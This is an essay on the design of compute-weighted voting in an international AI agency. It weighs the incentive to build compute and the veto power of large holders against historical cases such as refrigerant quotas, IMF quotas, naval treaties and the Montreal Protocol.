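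The firms' gamble seems to have paid off. By September 2024, R32 sold for 34,500 yuan a tonne, 165% more than at the start of 2023, according to the broker Guosen Securities (2024). Suppose a firm sold one extra tonne in each of the three base years, losing 5,000 yuan each time, and received one tonne of annual quota in return. If its costs stayed at 18,000 yuan a tonne, it would make 16,500 yuan in one year by selling that tonne at the 2024 price, more than the 15,000 yuan it had lost. Prices kept rising through 2025, and the government raised the 2026 quotas slightly to relieve appliance makers, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association.

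### Making waste gas to destroy it

Refrigerant makers also responded to a scheme that paid them to destroy a waste gas. The gas, HFC-23, comes from producing HCFC-22, an older refrigerant, and warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories that destroyed HFC-23 could sell credits for the emissions avoided. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) covered factories in developing countries, and Joint Implementation covered those in industrialised countries, including Russia.

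Factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. A factory earned thousands of credits for each extra tonne of HFC-23 it produced and burned. Just 19 projects together received over 540 million CDM credits, about a third of the total.

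*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study by the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider, found from project data that plants in the CDM made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than in periods when they could. Comparing periods at the same plant is useful because much about the plant stays the same between them.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three Russian Joint Implementation projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), both potent greenhouse gases. They compared how much waste gas the plants generated before and after a change in the credits the projects could claim. In 2011, all three projects removed safeguards from their project documents and raised waste gas generation to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters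 of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at least two plants made more waste gas without a corresponding rise in their main product. This counts against the explanation that waste gas rose only because production did.

Other researchers think the total damage may have been smaller than these cases suggest. The second of those studies covers only Russia, and a study of the CDM by the research institute RFF found errors in both directions. Some factories had increased HCFC production in 2001–2004, when the CDM was setting baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the errors may have cancelled out. This is only partly reassuring for the design of a voting rule, because voting power depends entirely on each voter's share of the total. Even if the total number of credits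 was right, factories that expanded in the base period still gained at the expense of those that didn't.

The EU, the largest buyer, stopped buying the credits in 2013, and global HFC-23 emissions soon exceeded their pre-CDM level, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. Once the payments ended, many producers may have begun releasing the gas instead of burning it. China later started its own programme, which paid less and excluded factories completed after it began, so nobody could build a plant to qualify. The eleven participating plants destroyed 98% of their HFC-23, according to UN documents based on reports verified by the World Bank.

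### Real activity, windfalls and false reports

A firm can receive more rights than it needs without changing its behaviour. For cement, Branger and colleagues' figures let us separate this windfall from the effect of firms' strategy. Compared with a rule that followed output exactly, firms gained allowances worth €278 million for 2013, net of the cost of their additional emissions. They would have gained €207 million even if none had adjusted production, because historical output was so much higher than current output. So about three-quarters of the gain was a windfall, and firms earned the remaining €71 million by making clinker to reach a threshold.

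Windfalls were common in carbon credits too. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably didn't represent additional emission cuts. Using them may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. When a project would have gone ahead anyway, its credits let a buyer elsewhere emit more without an additional cut to offset it. Factories generating extra waste don't explain most of the increase.

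Compute-weighted voting would produce many windfalls. A state would receive votes for all the data centres its companies were going to build anyway, and those votes would shift power without leading anyone to add chips. Critics of a compute formula could mistake a large shift in votes for proof of a race to build compute.

False reports are harder to detect, especially when firms are rewarded for destroying what they made. Burning HFC-23 leaves nothing in the atmosphere for outsiders to measure, so the evidence of how much a plant made is mostly the plant's own records. Kollmuss acknowledged that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. After the payments ended, companies in China reported that they were burning the gas, but Hu Jianxin of Peking University told Inside Climate News that there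 was no real verification.

Chips are easier to count than burned gas because inspectors can return to a data centre and find them still there. But a count doesn't show whether anyone uses the chips. A state could keep obsolete hardware plugged in to preserve its votes, much as cement makers put unnecessary clinker into their cement. That hardware would raise the state's count but, unlike new chips, add little to the danger.

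### How far firms are a guide to states

The firms in these cases could calculate what they would gain. A cement company knew the price of an allowance and how many it would lose if its output fell below the threshold, so it could compare the value of those allowances with the cost of shipping clinker abroad. A government has no market price for a vote, so it might ignore a small advantage that a plant manager would take, or spend far more on influence than a firm could justify.

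The size of the reward also matters. In the five-state example, the votes gained were worth less than 5% of the cost of a new unit. Chinese producers accepted losses of 22% to 33% on R32, and HFC-23 credits sold for many times what it cost to destroy the gas. The strong responses in those industries therefore don't show that states would respond strongly to a reward worth a few per cent of the cost. The cement case is a better guide to weak incentives because the carbon price was only about €8, but the thresholds there concentrated the reward on the last tonnes a plant needed to reach them.

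A cement maker with an idle kiln could also reach a threshold within the year, whereas data centres need chips, power and construction time. An annual recount would therefore influence states mainly through plans made years earlier. The refrigerant makers had three years' notice and used it to build, which suggests that an early announcement can offset slow construction.

Quotas also differ from vote shares in that the total can grow. If every Chinese producer sold more HFCs in 2020–2022, China's baseline rose and the industry could make more afterwards, whereas states that all expanded their compute at the same rate would gain no vote share. But each Chinese company was also competing for a share of the national quota, and those efforts partly cancelled out. The companies knew this and expanded anyway, because one that held back would have lost share to the others. A state in a compute race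 would face the same choice.

China was the only government whose own entitlement was at stake, and it behaved differently from its companies. Its cap under the Kigali Amendment would rise with base-year output, yet it stopped most new HFC factories with a year of the base period left. This is some evidence that a state may put other aims ahead of a larger entitlement, but it's weak. The government had already let companies build for two of the three base years, and their existing plants could make twice what they were selling.

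## Do states enlarge what is counted to gain votes or quotas?

Governments have bargained over quotas and seats for a century, which provides some direct evidence of whether states behave like the cement and refrigerant makers. The IMF has the longest record, because most of its votes follow a quota meant to reflect the size of each member's economy.

The IMF explains that a member's quota sets the most money it must provide, largely determines its votes, and is the basis for how much it can borrow. A larger quota therefore increases a member's maximum financial obligation as well as its votes. According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), the quota also sets the member's share when the Fund distributes special drawing rights, the Fund's own reserve asset. Forethought notes that every member also has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5% of the total.

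### The first quotas

In April 1943, Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official planning the International Monetary Fund, asked the economist Raymond Mikesell for a quota formula. It had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. Mikesell tried dozens of combinations over four days. He settled on 2% of national income, 5% of gold and dollar holdings, 10% of average imports and 10% of the maximum variation in exports, and then raised the result by the ratio of exports to national income. Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income, so he estimated the rest, with some freedom.

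Even so, he couldn't get China above France. At the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944, the Americans kept the formula secret and the larger countries negotiated.

| Country | Mikesell's formula, 1943 ($ million) | Conference committee, 1944 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | 763 | 1,200 |
| China | 350 | 550 |
| France | 700–800 | 450 |

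At Bretton Woods in 1944, the Soviet Union received an IMF quota 57% larger than the formula gave it, without having increased its exports. France's quota was over a third smaller than its formula figure, because President Roosevelt had promised China the fourth-largest quota. A few delegates gave Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who had devised the formula, more recent statistics, and he adjusted their countries' quotas slightly.

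South Africa and Venezuela, which had large reserves, preferred low quotas because members had to pay a quarter of their quota in gold, or a tenth of their gold and dollar holdings if that was smaller. Compute-weighted voting would give members no such reason to want fewer votes unless the agency also charged them according to their compute.

### Arguing over the formula

The present formula dates from 2008. It calculates each member's quota share as

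(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

where each variable is the member's share of the world total. T20 (2023), a network of think tanks that advises the G20, gives the definitions. Openness is the sum of current payments and receipts, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much receipts and capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years, and reserves are a 12-month average. The exponent shifts some of the total from large members to small ones. According to the IMF, its Executive Board wanted a formula whose results would be "broadly acceptable to the membership", which White would have recognised.

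Much of the argument has been about how to measure GDP. At market exchange rates, advanced economies produced 77.3% of the world's output in 1997–99, according to the IMF's *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2002). At purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, they produced 53.7%. The share of developing Asia, including Korea and Singapore, rose from 8.9% to 22.8%. To gain that much share through growth, Asia would have had to triple its output while output elsewhere stayed the same. The 2008 formula combines the two measures, with a weight of 60% on market rates and 40% on PPP.

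Smaller choices also matter. A three-year average of GDP favours fast-growing countries more than a five-year average does. In the same paper, staff warned against counting gross capital flows, because investors who buy and sell the same securities can inflate them. A government could have encouraged such trading cheaply, but the staff treated this as a measurement problem and accused nobody. A G20 paper lists the options still open for reform, including changing the weights (even to zero), redefining or adding variables, and altering the exponent.

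Governments don't always welcome statistics that make them look bigger, which suggests that a larger count isn't their main aim. In 2014, an international price survey led by the World Bank put China's economy, at PPP, close to America's in size. China's statistics bureau objected to the methods and wouldn't agree to publish the headline results for China, even though PPP figures raise China's calculated quota. Looking large has disadvantages elsewhere, for instance when other governments ask rich countries to contribute more.

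### What the reviews delivered

The formula only guides the Fund, and members set the actual quotas in periodic reviews. Some increases have gone to countries that had outgrown their quotas. In 2006, the IMF proposed special increases for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which were underrepresented according to the old formulas and all four variables then under discussion. Their economies had already grown, for reasons other than gaining votes.

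IMF quota changes often come late. Members completed the 14th review in 2010, and it took effect in 2016. At that pace, if chips last five years, as assumed earlier, a chip bought to influence a review would be obsolete before its owner gained any votes.

In 2019, during the 15th review of IMF quotas, the United States indicated that it would block a redistribution of quotas and extend the IMF's borrowing arrangements instead, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Quota reform impasse likely as IMF faces legitimacy crisis* (2019). That review ended without an increase. The 16th review, which the IMF announced in December 2023, would raise total quotas by 50%. Every member's quota would rise by the same 50%, so voting shares would not change, according to the Brazilian news report *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026).

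Even this increase has stalled. It needs the consent of members with 85% of the quotas, and by 29 October 2025 only 132 members with 72.78% had agreed (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*). The United States holds about 17%, so the others can't reach the threshold without it. The journalist David Lawder reports that the US appropriations bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out. In May, the Fund moved the deadline to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to get Congress's approval (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*).

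Any redistribution now waits for the 17th review. The IMFC, the committee of ministers and central bankers that advises the Fund, has endorsed the Diriyah principles as a guide to those talks. Bessent wants any realignment to rest on a new formula. He may have other reasons, but the United States would lose its veto if the Fund strictly applied the present formula. Major decisions need 85% of the votes, and the American share would fall to 13.99%, according to *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

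Expanding an economy has been a poor way to gain votes at the IMF. Brazil has lobbied for years for votes to be redistributed, and Japan still holds slightly more votes than China, whose economy is about four times as large.

### Did any state hoard reserves?

Reserves are a better test than GDP. A government can't simply order a larger economy, but its central bank can buy foreign currency.

The IMF's *Quota Formula Review*, a 2012 staff paper, records the concern that the reserves variable may reward states for accumulating too much. The staff considered capping the variable but found no clear benchmark for excessive reserves. They named no state that had accumulated reserves to raise its quota, and no published study seems to have found one.

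The reward is small because reserves have a weight of 5%. A country that raises its share of world reserves by one percentage point adds about 0.05 points to its calculated quota share. If world reserves total $12 trillion, that increase requires roughly $120 billion in additional reserves. The cost is much lower than $120 billion, because the country still owns the money and can earn interest on it. But the country gains only a calculated share, which may be disregarded at the next review.

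China has the most reserves. The Atlantic Council puts its score on this variable at 28.125, against 1.164 for the United States, which issues dollars and has little need to hold foreign currency. Reserves add about 1.4 points to China's calculated share. But China had other strong reasons to accumulate them, since buying dollars held down its exchange rate and protected it in a crisis. IMF staff also proposed dropping the variable in 2001, so a government that built up reserves over the next few years to raise its quota risked gaining nothing.

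None of this proves that nobody considered quotas. An extra 0.05 points would be a minor reason among several large ones, and reserve statistics couldn't show its influence.

The Atlantic Council also mentions a proposal from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank, that would reverse the incentive. It would add each member's share of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 1944 to the formula, so that large emitters would lose votes. The Fund hasn't adopted it.

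Commodity organisations resemble compute-weighted voting more closely. Forethought notes that they weight votes by exports and imports, and some also restrained exports. The International Coffee Agreements based exporting countries' votes on their export quotas or recent exports, and for long periods limited how much those countries could sell to importing members. While the quotas were in force, a country couldn't easily gain votes by exporting more. It had to bargain for a larger quota, and growers sold any surplus at a discount to countries outside the agreement.

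### Battleships and the Mutsu

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It gave each country a tonnage limit instead of votes, and it grandfathered these limits by basing them largely on the countries' existing fleets.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. He based it on existing strength and counted unfinished ships according to how complete they were. Japan disputed the arithmetic and asked for 10:10:7.

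The hardest argument was over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on his list of unfinished ships for Japan to scrap. Japan had commissioned her on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened, and its delegates insisted she was complete. Schoolchildren had reportedly helped pay for her, so giving her up would have been unpopular at home.

Japan would have built the *Mutsu* without a treaty. The shipyard laid her keel in 1918 and launched her in 1920, and the United States first suggested the conference in July 1921. Historians often describe Japan as having hurried the ship into service, but hurrying can have brought her completion forward by a few months at most.

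Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, while Britain was allowed to build two new ones and would scrap four. The argument over one Japanese ship therefore left the other two navies with four additional modern ones. The long-run limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, the 60% ratio that Hughes had proposed.

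Once the treaty had fixed the limits, a country couldn't raise its own by building another battleship. The navies turned to cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could have, and all five countries built cruisers at or near that size. Building cruisers didn't raise a country's limit either, so the race reflected ordinary naval rivalry.

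### Flags for fees

The dispute over Liberia's and Panama's seats on the maritime safety committee centered on registered tonnage, which a country can increase without building a ship. Knowing when the ships were registered would help show whether the two countries attracted them to gain influence.

The treaty that linked committee seats to tonnage dates from 1948, so it can't explain why Panama opened its register. Foreign owners were already using Panama's flag in the early 1920s, and two American liners switched to it in 1922 so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia passed its maritime law later in 1948, so the dates don't rule out a political motive there. But former US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius and his associates designed Liberia's register as a business that charged owners by the ton. The owners came for lower taxes and cheaper crews, and gained nothing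 from Liberia's place on a committee.

Later events support the same explanation. In 1961, after the Court's opinion, the organisation elected a new committee that included both countries. In 1978, an amendment opened the committee to every member, so tonnage no longer helped a country get a seat, but open registries kept growing.

Tonnage still brings some influence. Many shipping treaties enter into force only once states with a certain share of the world's tonnage have joined. A convention on ship recycling met its threshold in 2023 when Liberia and Bangladesh joined. Large registries also pay more of the maritime organisation's budget, and they evidently find the fees worth it. Liberia and Panama defended their influence in 1959 and 1960, but they had acquired it as a by-product of registering foreign ships for a fee.

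### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA comes closest to giving states influence for their technical capacity. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Under its Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The general membership elects the other governors.

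The phrase about source materials, chiefly uranium, let mining countries count as advanced. South Africa had little nuclear technology when governments negotiated the Statute in the mid-1950s, but it had a great deal of uranium, and it took the African seat. This is another case of states gaining by defining the measure.

The Statute has no formula for "most advanced", so the Board has to judge. In 1977 it replaced South Africa with Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had a reactor programme and was already enriching uranium. Losing the seat didn't stop South Africa from building six nuclear weapons. It returned to the Board in the 1990s, after dismantling them and ending apartheid. India, by contrast, kept its seat after testing a nuclear device in 1974.

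No study seems to show that any state expanded its nuclear programme to get on the Board. India set up its atomic energy commission in 1948, nine years before the agency existed. The usual explanations for such programmes are electricity, weapons and prestige. A seat might add a little prestige, but a country only needs to be ahead of its neighbours in nuclear technology to get one, and building more reactors would not get it a second. Even Argentina and Brazil, nuclear rivals for decades, have taken turns in the seat designated for Latin America.

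### Which responses to expect with compute

Redefining the measure is the most common response in these cases, and the easiest. Compute can be counted in many ways. A chip performs more operations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision, and the ratio differs between chip models. States with older or domestically designed chips would argue for the precision that favours them and for full credit for ageing hardware. This would not add any chips, but it might make the final measure a less accurate guide to who can carry out a dangerous training run.

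Governments could also overstate how much compute they have. In the 1980s, while OPEC members were arguing over whether oil reserves should count toward production quotas, several announced enormous increases in their reserves. The United Arab Emirates roughly tripled its figure in 1986, without discoveries on that scale. Some earlier estimates may have been too low, and outsiders couldn't check the new ones. Chips would be easier to check if governments let inspectors in.

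Relocation, the response that open registries encouraged, would mean competing to host data centres or to register their owners.

An agency would have to decide whether chips count when they leave the factory, when someone installs them or when the data centre has power. Governments would then rush to get their chips past whichever point it chose, as Japan rushed to complete the battleship *Mutsu*.

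None of these cases clearly shows a state building or accumulating something new mainly to gain votes or a quota. That should lower expectations of a race only somewhat, because none of the institutions rewarded each extra unit promptly and automatically. IMF members wait years for a redistribution that one country can block, the IAEA's Board uses its judgement, and the naval limits were fixed once the treaty was signed. The refrigerant makers expected each extra tonne they sold in the base years to raise their quota, and they built factories. Compute-weighted voting with an annual recount would give governments a similarly direct reward.

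## Does weighting by compute also put the limits in the hands of those they bind?

Compute-weighted voting could cause trouble even if no government ever added chips to gain votes. The states with the most chips usually have the most to lose from strict limits, and they would have the most say over how strict those limits are.

In the five-state example, A holds 75 of the 100 units of compute, so it can pass by itself any decision that needs two-thirds of the weighted votes. It could loosen a limit that the other four want to keep, or impose one that hurts only them. An obvious safeguard is to count states as well as compute, for example by requiring that two-thirds of the states (four of the five) support a decision and that those states hold at least half of all compute. A would then need three partners to pass anything, but the other four hold only 25 units between them, so they couldn't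 pass anything without A.

If a decision needs support from states that together hold at least a share q of all compute, any state that holds more than 1 − q can block it alone.

| Compute that supporters must hold | Share that can block alone | States that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | More than 50% | A |
| At least two-thirds | More than a third | A |
| At least 85% | More than 15% | A |
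| At least 90% | More than 10% | A and B |

(B has exactly 15%, so it just misses a veto under the 85% rule, which the IMF uses for major decisions.)

How harmful A's veto is depends on what A wants and on which limits apply if the agency decides nothing. The history of the ozone layer treaty provides some evidence on both.

### Votes by use of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, two families of chemicals that destroy ozone. For some decisions, the treaty weighted countries by how much of these chemicals they used.

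Governments argued about weights before they signed the ozone treaty. The draft let countries with a combined 40% of world CFC production hold up the treaty by not ratifying it. About a week before the signing, the United States proposed letting any country with at least 10% do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. Tom Clarkson, the head of New Zealand's delegation, compared this to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". American officials said they wanted to protect their industries from competitors in countries that didn't observe the treaty. Their proposal would have kept the treaty from taking effect until every rival country with a 10% share joined, but it would also have given each of those countries a veto.

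The final terms were closer to the draft. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) needed at least 11 ratifications, from states with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Because that year had already passed, no country could increase its weight in this test by using more CFCs.

Under Article 2(9)(c), the parties had to seek consensus on any later change to the limits and could vote only as a last resort. A change then needed two-thirds of the parties voting, and that majority had to account for at least 50% of all the parties' consumption. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, adjusted for how much ozone each chemical destroys, so a tonne of halon-1301 counted as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The treaty didn't specify a year for measuring consumption, which suggests that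 the test would have used recent figures. Adding a chemical to the list required two-thirds of the parties, with no consumption test.

This is the same double test as in the five-state example, but no member of the Protocol was in A's position. The United States, the largest user, accounted for roughly 30% of world consumption, so it needed allies to block a change. Compute is much more concentrated, so a 50% test would let the United States block a change alone.

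The parties apparently never took a weighted vote. They tightened the limits only once while the rule applied, in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme records that they followed the procedure in Article 2, which allows both consensus and a vote, but there is no sign that anyone added up the parties' consumption.

At the same meeting they agreed to drop the consumption test, and the amendment took effect in August 1992. A change to the limits still needs two-thirds of the parties voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries operating under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. Article 5 gives developing countries with low consumption extra time to comply. The rule remains in the consolidated text from the NUS Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

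It isn't clear which government proposed the change. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) explains it as a sign of new concern for developing countries with low consumption. These countries had been largely absent from the talks in Montreal but attended those in London.

The new rule gave developing countries a good deal of protection. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 54 parties present in London, of which, by a rough count, thirty were industrialised. If all 54 had voted, a change would have needed 36 votes. The industrialised countries could have tightened everyone's limits with the help of about six developing countries under the old rule, but would have needed about thirteen, a majority of the developing countries, under the new one.

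An AI agency could take away A's veto in the same way, but other states might get one, depending on where it drew the line between groups. If A, B and C count as large holders and D and E as small ones, B and C can outvote A within their group. But D and E can each block anything, because a majority of two requires both. If only A and B count as large holders, each has a veto. States could therefore also fight over the definition of a large holder.

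### Why heavy users wanted deeper cuts

The Montreal Protocol's consumption test could have let heavy users of CFCs keep its limits weak, but not all of them opposed limits. The United States asked for a 95% cut by the end of the century and settled for 50%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Several other heavy users resisted at first. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that powerful governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had adamantly opposed controls on CFCs, and he called the European Community the primary opponent.

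Robert Reinstein, another American negotiator, explains some of the reasons in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. DuPont, the American chemical company, was working on substitutes for CFCs, while its British competitor ICI didn't have any yet. A ban would create a market that DuPont was better placed to supply. The treaty also banned imports of the chemicals from countries outside it and allowed for later restrictions on products containing them. Without such restrictions, a Korean company could have kept using CFCs, which were cheaper than the substitutes, and taken over the American refrigerator market.

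Commercial advantage was only part of the reason. Scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and ozone loss increased the risk of skin cancer, especially for light-skinned people living far from the equator. Many of the richest countries therefore had a lot to fear from CFCs, which they also used heavily.

By 1990 the industrialised countries had largely come to support strict limits on CFCs. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the London meeting that the existing targets weren't ambitious enough, and many developed countries wanted to bring the CFC phase-out forward to 1997. The complaints came from countries that used less. According to UNEP, one developing country said it had to turn investors away because of the CFC quota on its industries. A vote weighted by CFC consumption would therefore have favoured stricter limits, the opposite of what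 the objection predicts.

This is only modest reassurance about AI. DuPont could give up one product and sell another to the same customers, but an AI company that gives up large training runs has no obvious replacement to sell. The damage from ozone loss was also easier to establish than the danger from a model nobody has trained yet. Large holders of compute may come to support limits for reasons of their own, but the agency's designers can't assume they will.

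### A cut that needed no further vote

Article 2(4) scheduled the 50% cut for July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of all consumption, decided otherwise. Any group with more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place. With one or two allies, the United States could have done so even if most other countries had turned against the cut.

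An AI agency could copy this by writing a schedule of stricter limits into its treaty. Under the double test, A could stop others from loosening the limits but would need three partners to loosen them itself. But if a two-thirds weighted vote were enough, A could cancel the schedule on its own.

The choice of default also matters in emergencies. In the MIRI researchers' treaty, an emergency change to the training thresholds lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. If the council weighted votes by compute, instead of giving each member one vote, A could end any emergency tightening by withholding its support. A default that kept the change unless the council rejected it would help only if A couldn't reject it alone.

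A default is harder to design for AI than for CFCs. Half of a country's 1986 consumption is the same quantity of ozone-destroying chemicals in any year. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, permits more capable models as algorithms improve, so a limit that nobody changes becomes looser in practice, and A could veto any attempt to tighten it. To prevent this, the schedule would have to lower the threshold regularly, and the negotiators would have to guess years ahead how fast algorithms will improve. If they guessed too low, they would need A's consent to correct the schedule.

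### Weights under a binding limit

The Montreal Protocol gave countries weight for using CFCs, but it also limited their use, so a country at its limit couldn't lawfully gain weight by using more. If every country were at its limit, their relative weights would be the same as in 1986, with a few exceptions. One exception let countries such as the Soviet Union add the output of plants already under construction to their 1986 production, if they finished the plants by the end of 1990. As with the battleship *Mutsu*, countries benefited from having construction under way when the talks began.

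Developing countries had more freedom, because those under Article 5 could delay the cuts by ten years as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. A country of a billion people could therefore consume up to 300,000 tonnes a year, far more than such countries were using. Reinstein recalls that the industrialised world accounted for 90% of consumption in 1987. If it had halved its consumption from 90 units to 45 while developing countries stayed at 10, the developing countries' share would have risen from 10% to 18%. If developing countries had also tripled their consumption to 30, their share would have reached 40%.

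There is no sign that any country consumed more CFCs to gain votes. The rule lasted less than four years, and developing countries had a better reason to consume more. Their average consumption in 1995–1997 would help set their later limits, much as consumption in the base years did for HFCs.

The London meeting also agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Industrialised countries would have reached zero around 2000, ten years before developing countries. If votes had still been weighted by current consumption, the countries still using CFCs would then have held all the voting weight. This gave rich countries a good reason to abandon the consumption test, though it is unclear whether their negotiators thought of it.

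These effects partly answer the first objection, that votes would reward states for building compute. Where an agency caps each state's stock of chips, a state that has reached its cap can't lawfully build more, so the votes give it no reason to try. States that are below their caps or exempt from them would still gain votes by building. A state could also want votes to help raise its own cap. If an agency restrained only training runs, no cap would stop states from building more compute to gain votes.

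### Votes for timber and forests

The tropical timber agreements are an example of weighted voting without a cap. The first, from 1983, created the International Tropical Timber Organization, which gives 1,000 votes to producing countries and 1,000 to consuming countries. Of the producers' votes, 400 are split equally among Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, then equally among the members in each region. Another 300 depend on each country's share of the producers' tropical forest resources, and the last 300 on the value of its recent net exports of tropical timber. Consumers' votes depend mostly on how much they import.

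Environmental campaigners charged that the voting formula rewarded logging, because a country gained votes by exporting more timber. They were right about the direction of the incentive, since a country that raised its share of producers' exports from 10% to 15% would gain 15 of the producers' 1,000 votes. But the formula gave forests the same weight as exports, so a country that cleared its forests to export timber would eventually lose votes too. A country that logged without clearing its forests could keep most of its forest votes while gaining others for exports.

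Members also paid into the administrative budget in proportion to their votes. Since the council usually decided by consensus, a few extra votes were worth little. No published study seems to show that a government increased logging to gain votes.

The charge that exporters and importers controlled the rules is harder to dismiss. A decision put to a vote needed separate majorities of the producers' and consumers' votes, so countries with large timber industries were well placed to block anything that threatened their trade. In 1989, producing countries objected strongly to a British-sponsored proposal to study labels for sustainably produced timber, and the council approved only a reworked version. But the organisation was meant to promote the timber trade as well as conservation, and it set no limits on logging. An agency that existed mainly to restrain AI would at least start with a different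 purpose.

### Getting powerful states to join

The best argument for weighted votes is that an agency can't achieve much without the largest holders of compute. If each of the five states has one vote, C, D and E can outvote A and B, though they hold only a tenth of the compute. A would have little reason to join an agency in which three small states could shut down its training runs. If A stayed out, the agency would cover only a quarter of the world's compute, and its members would limit their own training while A continued. The agency could therefore prevent more of the dangerous training by setting weak limits that A accepts than by setting strict ones that A ignores.

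Clarkson's comparison with whaling supports this argument. The International Whaling Commission gives each member one vote, and in 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to halt commercial whaling. Norway lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling. Even so, the ban helped reduce commercial catches to a small fraction of their earlier level. Equal votes produced a strict limit that most countries obeyed, and the few whaling countries outside it couldn't undo most of the benefit. An AI agency would be much less effective if the country outside its limits had 75% of the chips.

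Forethought likewise concludes that weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join, but also associates it with lower compliance and a greater risk that strong members will exploit weak ones. Both conclusions need caution, because Forethought's note is an informal review that drew heavily on conversations with language models. If they are right, the argument for weighted voting does more to explain why powerful states join than why any state complies.

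Forethought's example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, shows how much control a powerful state might give up. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it wanted the public-relations benefits of an international one. Under the interim agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European country. So it accepted a delay and still needed some partners, but kept a veto. Intelsat based votes on members' use of the system, and it had no reason to restrain that use.

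Forethought also suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries wouldn't accept weighted voting. This is less convincing, since a 1994 agreement offered the United States more influence and it still hasn't joined. The agreement guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the authority's council if it joined, and let groups of states with particular interests, such as the main consumers of the minerals, block decisions. President Clinton's administration signed it and sent it to the Senate, which hasn't approved it.

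The Montreal Protocol counts against the strongest version of the participation argument. The largest consumers of CFCs gave up their weighted votes and stayed in the treaty. They also paid for a fund to help developing countries comply, and shared control of it equally with those countries. Gallagher reports that the fund would start with $160 million for three years and could grow to $240 million if countries such as India and China joined. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and guidelines for transferring replacement technology. Money, technology and the threat of trade restrictions can therefore bring in countries that votes alone wouldn't. But the heavy users wanted to phase out CFCs by then,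 so they lost little by giving up their votes. A government that expected the agency to halt its most valuable AI projects would be less willing to give up its veto.

A large holder may also want limits to restrain its rivals. In the ozone talks, the European Community wanted to control production, while the United States wanted to control consumption. According to ADST, Europe exported about 40% of the chemicals it made. Under a production limit, it could cut exports and keep supplying its own customers, leaving importing countries short. The choice of limit would therefore decide who suffered from it. The two sides eventually agreed to control both production and consumption.

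A, which holds most of the world's compute, could also gain from limits. If an agreement halted larger training runs but let everyone keep using existing models, A could keep earning money from its data centres without paying to train the next model, and B would find it much harder to catch up. A might still refuse, because it would give up the gains it hoped for from better models. But it could easily favour limits that preserve its lead while opposing an equally strict limit on the total number of chips.

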